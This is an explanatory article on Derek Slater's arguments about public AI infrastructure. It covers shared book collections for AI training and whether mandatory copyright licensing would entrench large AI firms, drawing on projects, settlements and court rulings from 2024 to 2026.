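# Derek Slater on public AI and public infrastructure for artificial intelligence

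## Who is Derek Slater, and what does "public AI" mean?

Derek Slater is a technology policy strategist who writes about copyright, competition and artificial intelligence. Public AI means AI systems whose computing power, training data or models the public pays for, can use, or governs. Its advocates want such systems so that societies do not have to depend on a few large firms for AI. Slater's writing on AI from 2024 and 2025 is mostly about one part of this, the training data (the books, articles and images from which a model learns), and much less about who owns the computers or builds the models.

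Slater holds a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard College and was the first student fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society. He was also activism coordinator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before he joined Google's public policy team in 2007. He stayed until 2022 and spent the last three years as Global Director of Information Policy, according to his contributor page, Tech Policy Press' *Derek Slater*. An older biography, the National Academies' *Derek Slater*, lists supporting Google's advocacy on copyright and telecommunications policy around the world as part of his job. He and Betsy Masiello are the founding partners of Proteus Strategies, a consultancy for technology policy strategy and advocacy, and wrote an early article on generative AI and copyright, Slater and Masiello's *Beyond Copyright* (2023). His time at Google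 is relevant to his later arguments because he worked on the company's side of copyright disputes and now argues that strict copyright rules would give Google an advantage over its smaller rivals.

### The AI stack

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter about a broken boiler. The chat window is the application. It passes the request to a model, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) used to generate the letter. Developers set those numbers by training the model on data, which might include novels, web pages and guides to tenancy law. Both training the model and drafting the letter require compute, which in practice means thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. People who work on AI policy call these layers the AI stack. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung with support from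 the think tank Open Future, treats compute, data and models as the core layers. It leaves applications aside because they depend on the other three.

Compute tends to concentrate because it costs so much. In 2024, xAI built a cluster to train its model Grok that grew from 100,000 to 200,000 Nvidia chips by the end of the year, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars. Nvidia dominates the market for such chips, and most AI researchers rely on its proprietary software, CUDA, so a competitor has to offer more than a good chip. Companies without their own data centres rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. According to estimates that Sieker and colleagues cite, those three supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and start-ups paid most of their capital back to them for cloud services.

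At the data layer, a start-up with a good training method may still lack material to train on, because only some data is easy to get. Anyone with enough storage can copy much of the open web, but only the owners of large platforms have everything their users post there. Large collections of scanned books are also hard to build. Google has scanned about 40 million books, and Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* that a comparable effort would cost many hundreds of millions of dollars.

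At the model layer, a developer has to meet both of those costs and also pay for the chips that answer users' questions. Large firms have a further advantage because they can use feedback from their many users to improve the next version. Even so, this is probably the layer where a lead is hardest to keep. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can adapt them or "distil" the model, which means training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, into versions with between 1.5 and 70 billion. Sieker and colleagues conclude that concentrated compute does not automatically produce a lasting concentration of capability. But they put the cost of DeepSeek's infrastructure at about $1.6 billion, and somebody has to pay for a large model before anyone can distil it.

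### Two ways of defining public AI

The Public AI Network (2024) gave the fullest early definition in a white paper published for an event at the Library of Congress in August 2024 and revised that October. The network credits the phrase "public AI" to the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, and says public AI has three essential features.

Public access means that everyone can use the capabilities that matter for taking part in public life, free or at cost. Publishing the code is not always enough, because language, money and geography also keep people from using a tool. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control over development. The network wants the public to participate from the planning stage onwards, and wants some mechanism that obliges developers to change course when the public objects, because the usual audits and regulation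 come from outside, often after the harm. The third feature, permanent public goods, requires someone to fund and maintain the system in a way that prevents a private owner from closing it off later.

A company's free chatbot shows how the three features differ. It may offer broad access today, but the company can start charging next year, and users have no vote on that or anything else about the product. The network is sceptical of current low prices for this reason, and points to social media, search and app stores as earlier services that locked customers in.

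It also explains why it uses a new term. It argues that "open source AI", "responsible AI" and "democratic AI" describe worthwhile aims but leave out too much about how AI is developed and for whom, and that companies have begun to use the words for their own purposes.

Sieker and colleagues start from similar criteria, judging AI infrastructure by its public attributes, public functions and public control. Attributes include openness, accessibility and interoperability. Infrastructure has a public function if it serves some public-interest goal. Public control can come through oversight, funding or production, and does not require state ownership. They place the network's access and permanence under attributes, and its accountability under both functions and control. They then set out a "gradient of publicness" with six levels.

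| Level | Type | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial component with public attributes | PyTorch, software for building models that Meta released as open source | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a company whose site lets people share models and datasets | High | Moderate | Low |
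| 3 | Public computing infrastructure | AI Factories, supercomputers in the European Union | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 4 | Public provision of components | Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of voice recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5 | Full stack on commercial compute | OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for compute |
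| 6 | Full public stack | Alia, a language model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Control is high at level 4 but low at level 5, and OLMo ranks above Common Voice because it covers more of the stack. So the gradient measures both how public a project is and how much of an AI system it includes. Sieker and colleagues describe systems at the top level as free from commercial dependencies, but they also say that a government with its own data centres would still need Nvidia's chips.

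The network's definition sets a "minimum viable set of requirements" that a project either meets or doesn't, whereas the gradient allows for degrees of publicness. The gradient is more useful to a ministry with a limited budget because it shows what would have to change for a given project to become more public. But it can also put software that a large company built and still leads on the same scale as a public institution's model, and the network disliked a similar looseness in the older terms.

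### Open, public and publicly funded

DeepSeek's R1 shows how a model can be open without being public. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights, and within a week people had posted more than 500 derivative versions on Hugging Face. The search company Perplexity later released an "un-censored" version. Openness had a real benefit here because it let Perplexity undo a decision it disagreed with. But nobody outside DeepSeek had a say in the original decision, and the company did not release the original training data, so outsiders cannot fully check what went into the model. Sieker and colleagues accept that open-weight models like R1 help other developers, but still rate their overall publicness as limited.

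The European Union's AI Factories are the reverse case. Public money pays for much of their computing power, which is meant for start-ups and research institutions, but the authors call its public attributes "unclear" unless specific conditions govern access. Without them, a start-up could train a model on chips that taxpayers helped to buy and keep the weights, data and revenue to itself. Whether governments should attach conditions is a question of compute policy, but the case matters to the definition because it shows that public funding does not guarantee openness.

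### Fair use and licensing

Sieker and colleagues think datasets are easier to make highly public than models because they need less commercial computing power. The main obstacle at the data layer is legal, and two terms recur in the dispute over it.

Fair use is a doctrine in US law that allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) recounts how courts have accepted it for search engines, book digitisation and plagiarism detection, even though all of these involved copying works on a large scale. AI developers say training is similar because a model draws facts and patterns from a text and is not meant to pass on the author's expression, although models do sometimes memorise passages.

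Under a licensing requirement, developers would have to get permission from copyright holders, usually for a fee, before training on their works. Some developers already sign licences voluntarily, so the debate is about whether the law should require all of them to. European Union law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, but rightsholders can opt out where the training is commercial.

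### Slater's texts of 2024 and 2025

Four texts carry most of Slater's argument.

- In April 2024 Tarkowski and colleagues, who include Slater and Masiello, mapped possible routes to a "books data commons", a shared collection of digitised books that would spare each developer from having to acquire and scan its own.
- Later that year the US Justice Department held a workshop with Stanford University on competition in AI, and Slater's *Comment in re* (2024) told the department that barriers to training data protect established technology and media companies and also affect the people who use AI tools, artists among them.
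- In June 2025 Slater (2025), in *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers*, argued that compulsory licences would neither stop automation nor pay individual artists much, and suggested other measures, including collective bargaining and direct funding for the arts.
- In October 2025 Carrier and Slater, the former a law professor at Rutgers who specialises in antitrust and intellectual property, made the competition argument at greater length: the limits on copyright, fair use among them, help new companies to challenge old ones.

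Only the first of these is about building a shared resource. The other three are about what the law should let developers do, and a broad reading of fair use would be available to Google and Meta as much as to a university or a public laboratory. Even the books paper leaves partly open how public its collection would be. It uses "commons" to mean a resource that is broadly shared and accessible, and by design it does not choose a form of governance, so the collection could end up with strong public control or very little. The collection would be at level 4 on the gradient if it had public funding or a public host.

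Alek Tarkowski of Open Future links this work to the wider movement, having co-written both the books paper and the Bertelsmann white paper. Slater is neither an author nor a listed reviewer of the white paper, and its proposals for public computing and public models are not his. Carrier and Slater concede that access to data is "only one of many considerations" in limiting monopoly power over AI. Their two examples of measures outside copyright are antitrust action against tying, where a seller supplies one product only to customers who buy another, and labour law to support creators.

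## How would a shared collection of books for AI training work?

In February 2024, Open Future, Proteus Strategies and Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open copyright licences, held workshops on whether AI developers could share one lawful collection of digitised books. They invited model developers, copyright scholars and librarians. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it. Tarkowski and colleagues published their paper that April. They thank participants by name but state that the paper expresses only their own views, and they do not recommend a single approach.

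The background was a controversy over Books3, a dataset of more than 170,000 books that developers had used to train AI models. The books probably came from a website that lacked permission to distribute all of them, and plaintiffs cited the dataset in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg.

### Why developers want books

Developers split books into chunks and shuffle them before training a model. In the paper's example, they cut a 900-page book into about 50 chunks and convert the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each chunk is still longer than most web pages, and Tarkowski and colleagues argue that long passages help a model connect ideas. They add that books are edited, have reliable author and date information, and cover centuries and languages that the web covers poorly.

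They report no experiment that isolates the effect of books, and they base part of their case on an analogy with what reading does for human brains. Later practice gives some support to their argument about length. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of K2-V2, an open-weight reasoning model, used Harvard's scanned books as a source of long documents in a later stage of training.

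Google's 40 million scans came largely from partnerships with libraries, which lent their books and got digital copies back. According to one estimate in the paper, the first 25 million cost $400 million, or about $16 a book. That is cheap per book, but few universities or start-ups could afford the total.

### Public domain and openly licensed books

A shared collection could include only books that anyone may already copy. Some are in the public domain, usually because their copyright has expired. In the United States in 2024, this included all books published before 1929, and the cut-off moves forward a year each January. Others are newer books whose copyright owners chose an open licence, such as a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse with credit to the author. If someone has already scanned these books, obtaining them can cost almost nothing.

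Working out which books qualify is harder. US books from 1929 to 1963 are also in the public domain if the owner never renewed the copyright, but the renewal records are difficult to consult. In most other countries, copyright lasts 50 or 70 years after the author's death, so a librarian has to find out when each author died. For books under open licences, it is unclear how a developer should credit one book among the millions used to train a model.

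The larger drawback is that only a small fraction of all books qualify for this route, and most of those are old. A model trained on them alone would pick up outdated language and old misconceptions about race and gender. Tarkowski and colleagues suggest a drive to get more authors to choose open licences, but concede that it would not bring in most past works.

The paper's precedent is the Pile, a dataset that the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It contained Books3, along with 28,752 old books from the volunteer library Project Gutenberg and 17,868 books by otherwise unpublished authors. Rightsholders demanded its removal from various websites, and EleutherAI announced a replacement that would use only public domain and openly licensed text. This replacement was still only a plan when the paper came out.

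### Books still in copyright

The other route relies on exceptions in copyright law and would open up far more books. In the United States, the exception would be fair use. The European Union's exception for text and data mining requires lawful access to the work, and Japan's exception doesn't let copyright owners opt out. Most countries have no exception that clearly permits training. Even in the United States, an operator that misjudged fair use could owe billions of dollars in damages, and courts have only recently begun to rule on AI training itself.

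The precedent is HathiTrust, a non-profit that US research libraries founded in 2008 to look after the scans they got back from Google. The Authors Guild sued it, and federal courts held in 2012 and 2014 that its uses of the books were fair use. Its Research Center gave scholars a way to analyse more than 18 million volumes, about 58% of them in copyright. They worked inside a "data capsule", a virtual computer on the Center's servers that restricted what they could take out. The appeals court noted the importance of such controls. HathiTrust showed that computational access to copyrighted books was possible at this scale, but the Center's tools did not let scholars handle text in the way AI training requires.

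An operator also needs copies it can use, and buying e-books rarely provides them. Sellers' terms often forbid data mining, and most e-books from major publishers carry digital locks that are generally illegal to break, even for a lawful purpose. HathiTrust has scans of printed books, but Google attached contractual restrictions to them. Tarkowski and colleagues think Google is unlikely to share its own scans while they give it an advantage. They mention that policymakers could remove the obstacles to sharing existing scans, or even compel sharing. Tarkowski and colleagues would focus any new scanning on languages that earlier projects neglected.

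According to its *HTRC Transition FAQ*, HathiTrust plans to stop funding the Research Center at the end of 2026, partly because many member libraries rarely used it. The data capsule was the only way to run computational analysis on HathiTrust's in-copyright books, and HathiTrust had not decided whether or how to replace it.

### One out-of-print book on both routes

Suppose a small American press published a history of a textile town in 1971, with a proper copyright notice. The press has closed, the author is dead and no shop sells the book. A university library owns a copy, Google scanned it, and HathiTrust stores the scan.

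A public domain collection would leave this book out. The owner of the rights could change that. California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Rights and Copyright Issues* explains that HathiTrust lets rightsholders open a closed book under a Creative Commons licence. But the owner might be the author's daughter or whoever bought what was left of the press, and either may not know they own the rights. Even a developer with money for a licence could not look up the owner, because there is no official register. Tarkowski and colleagues believe most in-copyright books are in roughly this position.

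Under the exceptions route, the book would be included by default. It has no e-book edition, so there is no digital lock to bypass. In the data capsule, a historian could run a program over the text and export the results. HathiTrust's *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* lists word counts and topic models among the permitted exports. An AI developer would need more, because the training program has to process the full text and the developer has to export the finished model. The operator would therefore need a fair use argument that covers training, and either Google's agreement or a new scan.

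The operator might also let owners withdraw their books. The daughter could then withdraw hers, but only if she knew about the collection and could prove she owned the rights. If she did nothing, the second collection would include the book and the first would not.

### Who runs the collection, and who pays?

Tarkowski and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the collection could set up advisory bodies of users and other interested groups. The operator could let anyone download the books, as EleutherAI did with the Pile, or admit only approved users, as HathiTrust did. Requiring approval could help the operator influence developers, who might accept conditions on how they build and use their models to get the books. Tarkowski and colleagues admit that good behaviour would be hard to define and harder to enforce.

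The paper also discusses charging heavy commercial users for access to the collection, which could pay for its upkeep, while letting researchers in free. Wikimedia already sells a service to companies that reuse its content in large volumes. A separate idea from the workshops was that large commercial users might pay into a fund for the people whose work is in the collection, or for writers in general.

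### What has been built since 2024

In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released a successor to the Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Common Pile v0.1*. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. The books include pre-1929 volumes that the Internet Archive digitised for HathiTrust members, and a selection from the Library of Congress. To test the data, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. This shows that lawful text is good enough, at least for small models of the 2023 generation. It is weaker evidence about books, because code makes up more than half of the dataset.

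The same month, the Institutional Data Initiative at Harvard released a much larger set of books. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, started with the 1,075,899 volumes listed in Harvard Library's Google Books collection. They checked each against HathiTrust's rights database and published the text of 983,004, about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. By comparison, the larger Common Pile model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Retrieving the scans from Google took at least 15 days, and the team thanks Google Books for having "cleared the way for their release". Evidently, Google's contracts don't have to prevent such a release when the books are in the public domain and Google is willing.

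Developers' later use of the collection fits the 2024 paper's warning about old books. Besides K2-V2, Lowry-Duda and colleagues name TypewriterLM, trained only on text from before 1913, and talkie-1930, trained only on text from before 1931. The makers of both models wanted historical language.

European libraries have a similar problem. In Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025), Paul Keller explains that each library can get only its own scans back from Google, so only Google has structured access to the whole set, even where the books are in the public domain. Keller proposes a joint collection of these public domain books, governed by the libraries that contribute. Running it would take at least four staff and €500,000 to €750,000 a year, far less than the cost of scanning. The collection is still a plan, and Keller notes that public funding for the long-term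 upkeep of such infrastructure is lacking. *GRIN Transfer* (2025) presents a tool that libraries can already use to retrieve their scans from Google, and the National Library of Scotland has tried it.

The Public Interest Corpus project deals with books still in copyright. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work widely read, and Northeastern University Library began planning it in December 2024 with $350,000 from the Mellon Foundation. Dan Cohen, Northeastern's library dean, announced this in *Books, AI, and the Public Good* (2024) and co-wrote the final report of April 2026. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* summarises the report's main recommendations, which are to serve academic and non-profit researchers, to rely on fair use for non-commercial research, and to work through an existing body such as HathiTrust.

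That August the Mellon Foundation gave HathiTrust $5 million over five years to put the framework into practice as Transparent Books. HathiTrust will run the corpus, Northeastern will build the search and text-mining tools, and Authors Alliance (2026) will lead the policy work. The partners intend to supply text for uses including specialised language models, which goes beyond what the data capsule allowed.

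| Project | Contents | Who may use it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes, partly books, all public domain or openly licensed | Anyone, under each work's open licence | Released June 2025 |
| Institutional Books | 983,004 public domain volumes | At launch, registered users for non-commercial purposes | Released June 2025, annotated version August 2026 |
| European Books Data Commons | Public domain books from European libraries | Free for non-commercial use, with conditions and possibly fees for companies | Outline, November 2025 |
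| Public Interest Corpus (now Transparent Books) | HathiTrust's 19 million volumes, many in copyright | Academic and non-commercial users | Five-year grant, August 2026 |

The rules on commercial use matter particularly for Slater's argument because the aim of the 2024 paper was to get books to "upstarts" and entrepreneurs so that a few companies would not dominate AI. Yet a start-up with a product to sell could not use Institutional Books under its launch terms, and Transparent Books is not for commercial users either. In Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025), Tarkowski defends the Harvard terms, arguing that controlled access lets a library bargain with the largest AI companies for something in return. That may well help fund the collection, but it does little for a small company, which has less to offer.

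Large AI companies are also among the donors. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the Harvard work with unrestricted gifts, and OpenAI gave $50 million in 2025 to a group of research institutions that includes Oxford's Bodleian Library. Newsday reported that when OpenAI approached the Boston Public Library, the library made clear that anything it digitised would be for everyone.

Keller, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, says explicitly that the European outline builds on it. The links to the other projects are looser. Aaron Gokaslan of Cornell and Jennifer Vinopal of HathiTrust both attended the 2024 workshops. Gokaslan later co-wrote the Common Pile paper, and Vinopal advised the Harvard team. In *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books*, Cohen (2026) traces the Public Interest Corpus to an essay he wrote with Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance in May 2024, a month after the paper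 appeared. People in a small field were working on the same problem, which alone could explain the resemblance.

### Consent

Many writers object to the use of their books for training unless they are asked first. Tarkowski and colleagues reject an opt-in rule because so few owners could be found, but they think a collection could allow opt-outs and remain useful. Nobody actively manages most in-copyright books, so those would stay in. Tarkowski and colleagues expect a language model to work adequately without the most famous writers' books, though they offer no measurements to support this. They also discuss limited opt-outs, for example from commercial uses only.

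It is not obvious who should have the choice, especially for an anthology, which could have dozens of copyright owners. Scholars complained when the publishers Wiley and Taylor & Francis sold AI training rights without asking the authors, although Authors Alliance suspects that the contracts allowed it. Tarkowski and colleagues raise the possibility that authors might opt out even when a publisher holds the copyright, but they recognize that this would cause trouble if author and publisher disagreed.

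Three of the projects mostly avoid the problem by leaving out books known to be in copyright. Kandpal and colleagues accept only licences that permit any use, and excluded sources where they suspected someone other than the owner had attached the licence. They acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence years ago may never have thought about AI. Cargnelutti and colleagues invite rightsholders to report mistakes and promise to review their reports. Keller says the European project still has to specify details such as opt-out flags and a takedown process.

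The Public Interest Corpus would include copyrighted books without asking each owner for permission. Cohen (2026) writes in *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* that its planners would keep the text in a secure system with verified users and encourage researchers to credit the books they use. Authors took part in the planning workshops, and the novelist Robin Sloan sat on the advisory board. Cohen writes that libraries take account of "consent, credit, and compensation". Authors Alliance's *Releasing The Public Interest Corpus Principles and Goals* (2025) covers credit in some detail, but the principles and goals include neither payment to authors nor a way for an author to withdraw a book.

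## Would requiring copyright licences weaken or strengthen the largest companies?

Slater argues that a licensing requirement would leave the big technology companies better off, though its supporters often present it as a check on those companies, which would have to pay for material they now take for free. The steps of his argument below combine *Comment in re* with the two 2025 articles, one by Slater alone and one by Carrier and Slater.

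### The argument in five steps

1. Clearing rights is expensive. The owners of old books are hard to trace, and the web adds to the difficulty because copyright attaches automatically to almost everything people write there. Reddit users own the rights to their own comments. Old publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the author or the publisher could license a book for training.
2. The largest companies already hold a great deal of data. Google's and Meta's terms of service let them train on what people post to YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, each of which has more than a billion users. Google also has its scanned books. A start-up would have to pay for a substitute.
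3. Most of the fees would go to large media companies. Universal Music Group owns the publishing rights to more than 5 million songs, and Getty claims to have 625 million assets in its collection. Such companies can license works in bulk.
4. Individual creators would get little, because each work is a tiny part of the training data.
5. A licensed model can replace an illustrator as easily as an unlicensed one can. A record label could train a model on the catalogue it already owns and then spend less on musicians.

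The points about costs, data and media companies concern competition, while those about pay and replacement concern creators. Either set could be right even if the other is wrong, since a licensing rule could entrench Google and still get novelists paid well.

Carrier and Slater also expect some owners to refuse licences, especially to anyone whose product threatens their business. They give the example of the American film industry, which fought the video recorder but later earned more from it than from the box office. Owners might also neglect uses that bring in little money, such as models for biomedical research. In *Comment in re*, Slater complained that the Justice Department's workshop had considered artists who want to control training but not those who use AI tools. He also argued that control over training would make artists gatekeepers in fields far from the arts.

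### Shadow libraries and news summaries

Many developers got their books from shadow libraries, websites that distribute copies without authorisation. Carrier and Slater argue that if this were banned, every newcomer would have to scan millions of books for itself, which Google has already done. They think authors would gain little from a ban, because a developer could buy one second-hand copy of each book. But the same argument would excuse almost any unlawful shortcut that a small company needs to catch up, and Meta, a large company, also used shadow libraries. A shared, lawful collection would give newcomers the books they need without unauthorised copies.

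Their other example is the news summary. If someone asks the AI search service Perplexity about tariffs, it fetches relevant web pages and writes an answer from them. Publishers object that readers then have no reason to visit their sites. Carrier and Slater answer that newspapers constantly reuse facts from one another, and that a property right in facts would let whoever first published a fact stop everyone else from using it. They warn that the European Union's special protection for databases failed to bring the investment its supporters had promised.

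Their argument about facts is strong, because copyright has never covered facts. Their competition argument applies less well here. Free use of news helps Perplexity challenge Google, but it also helps Google, which puts its own AI summaries above its search results.

### Fifty cents a work

To show how little creators would earn, Slater uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that developers trained on more than 2 billion images in 2022. Stability AI, one of the first companies to commercialise it, was worth about $1 billion when the model became prominent. If the company had sold everything it owned and given the proceeds to artists, each image would have earned:

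$1 billion ÷ 2 billion images = $0.50

The calculation is generous in one way, since no company gives away its entire value. But it assumes a fixed valuation, a fixed number of works and a single payment, and changing any of these changes the result a lot. The other rows below are hypothetical.

| Assumption | Total payment | Works | Per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater's sum | $1 billion, once | 2 billion | $0.50 |
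| Company worth 100 times more | $100 billion, once | 2 billion | $50 |
| Dataset 100 times smaller | $1 billion, once | 20 million | $50 |
| 5% of a $1 billion valuation each year | $50 million a year | 2 billion | $0.025 a year |
| 5% of a $100 billion valuation each year | $5 billion a year | 2 billion | $2.50 a year |

An illustrator with 400 images in the dataset would get $200 once on Slater's assumptions, or $1,000 a year on those in the last row. Either amount would help, but neither would replace a salary. The calculation leaves out payments that other developers might make for the same images. Slater's conclusion therefore holds up fairly well for general-purpose models, although the figure of fifty cents does not. The conclusion is much weaker for a specialised model whose developer needs a few particular works. Carrier and Slater say that calculations for other companies are "no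 more encouraging", citing a legal settlement over pirated books.

### The Anthropic settlement

In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between the AI company Anthropic and authors whose books it had copied. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, of which authors or publishers had claimed 91%. The payment per book is roughly 6,000 times Slater's fifty cents.

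Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, however, was for pirated copies rather than for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled in 2025 that training on the books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of them from pirate websites. The authors therefore had a strong claim over the copies and, in that court, none over the training. If Anthropic had bought every book, the ruling would have left it little reason to pay. The amount presumably reflects what Anthropic feared losing at trial, so it is a poor guide to the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on. The average payment per book also depends on which books qualified, and most of the millions did not.

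The division of the money is better evidence for Slater's view. Before the settlement received final approval, Carrier and Slater estimated that publishers and the authors' lawyers would take more than 60% and that authors would generally get $1,500 a book. The judge later rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Still, $1,500 is a meaningful sum for a book that has stopped selling.

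### The case for paying

The most direct reply to Carrier and Slater came from Copyhype (2025), a blog on copyright law. It argues that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity, and nobody claims that these payments threaten competition. It asks why authors should be the only suppliers who may not negotiate. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* similarly complains that training AI on copyrighted work for free turns the copyright owners into "unwilling donors" of seed capital.

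Copyhype also blames the companies for the lack of a working market. Meta began to seek licences for books, then found most of them on the shadow library LibGen. Meta gave up on licensing after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described getting permission as a "legal/practice/business slog". If buyers can take something for free, nobody will build the collective licences or standard contracts that would make it easy to buy. On this view, today's high clearance costs partly result from the behaviour that Slater wants the law to allow.

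Data is expensive to collect even without licence fees. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars on its own scanning to get a dataset that its competitors would not have. Few start-ups could afford that. A publisher that sold them clean files along with permission to use them might save them money.

Copyhype's broadest point comes from Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California. Barnett argues that if nobody can charge for data, a company that only produces or curates it will struggle to find investors. Data production will then move inside large firms that can pay for it from other businesses, such as advertising or cloud services. Those firms are hard to imitate, so weak rights would raise the cost of entry and increase concentration.

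Barnett's argument is the most serious challenge to Slater because Barnett accepts Slater's aim but predicts the opposite result. It is most convincing for material made specially for AI, such as expert answers to medical questions, where licence fees may be the only income. It applies less to novels already in print, which authors wrote for readers. Current journalism falls in between, and the argument applies to it more strongly as more readers get their news from AI summaries.

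The comparison with chips is weak in one respect, because any number of companies can train on the same book, while two cannot use the same chip at once. A fee therefore excludes users who cannot pay it, even though their use of the book would add no cost. The usual defence of copyright is that fewer people would write books without such fees. How far this applies to training fees depends on their size.

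Slater's argument that licensing would protect the largest companies does not readily explain why Meta and OpenAI fight it in court. One possible explanation is that a licensing rule could cost Meta billions and still hurt a start-up more, relative to what each can afford. Meta's opposition does not refute Slater, but it suggests that Meta does not expect the protection to be worth the cost.

### Can licensing cost too much and pay too little?

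Slater says that licences would be ruinously expensive for small developers and also that creators would earn almost nothing from them. This sounds contradictory, but the developer's bill has two parts:

total cost = number of works × (fee + cost of finding the owner and agreeing terms)

Both of Slater's claims would be true if, for example, a start-up wanted 10 million works, each owner accepted $0.50, and finding and signing each owner cost $20 in staff time. The start-up would spend $205 million, and owners would receive $5 million of it.

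Slater's claims that licences would earn creators little and would keep out start-ups are harder to reconcile when one company can license millions of works at once. A start-up licensing 10 million images from a large agency at $0.50 each would pay $5 million plus the cost of one contract, which many investors could fund. If the agency charged far more, the price would again keep start-ups out, but somebody would be earning a lot, and Slater would have to rely on his claim that media companies would keep the money. A collective licence priced as a share of revenue would lower the barrier further, because a start-up with no sales would owe nothing at first.

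The two claims are most consistent with each other for works with no agent, such as web comments and out-of-print books. Slater's objection is strong against a rule that requires individual permission for everything, but against a collective licence or a levy he has to rely on the payments being small and on automation.

Some critics of AI companies want to go further than existing copyright. Malone and Pasquale (2026) propose a separate right to control AI training in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.'*. They and Andrew Ting justify it in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* on the grounds that AI systems process information faster and more cheaply than people. The right would give creators a claim on revenue even if courts decide that training is fair use. But because it is an exclusive right, developers would again need to find each owner, unless intermediaries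 did it for them.

### What Slater would do instead

Slater prefers measures aimed at the harms themselves:

- Rules on outputs would limit the commercial use of an artist's voice, name or likeness, whatever the model had learned from.
- Collective bargaining can protect pay directly. After the 2023 strikes, Hollywood studios agreed not to pay writers less because an AI had produced the first draft.
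- Antitrust action would help artists who have no union by preserving competition for their work. Slater's example is the US government's successful challenge to the merger of Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, which threatened to lower authors' advances.
- Taxes and public spending could share out the gains from AI through direct funding for artists and venues, or through a tax on systems whose outputs replace certain kinds of work.

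Unlike licensing alone, these measures address automation. But they would leave most authors unpaid for past training, and freelance illustrators cannot strike against a company that has never employed them. Slater describes the agenda as badly in need of development, and he gives no budget or tax rate for it. Licensing is at least a specific proposal, and a government could adopt it alongside Slater's measures.

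### What the courts have decided

Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He considered its use highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books, and the thirteen authors who sued had no evidence that it harmed the market for their books (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026).

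However, Chhabria suggested another argument that authors could make: a model might flood the market with competing books, and this "market dilution" could count against fair use even if none of the new books copied an old one. Slater had already argued against this idea before the ruling, on the grounds that copyright exists to encourage new works and so is hardly meant to prevent a flood of them.

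The two rulings favour Slater's reading of the law, but they provide little evidence about his economic prediction because neither judge imposed a licensing requirement. Both rulings were also limited to the facts before the court, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes. In June 2026 the *Kadrey* plaintiffs asked Chhabria to authorise an appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They were still pursuing a claim that Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*.

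The first appeal court to rule on AI training, however, decided against the developer. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had founded Ross Intelligence, whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. Thomson Reuters sued, and on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the copying was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

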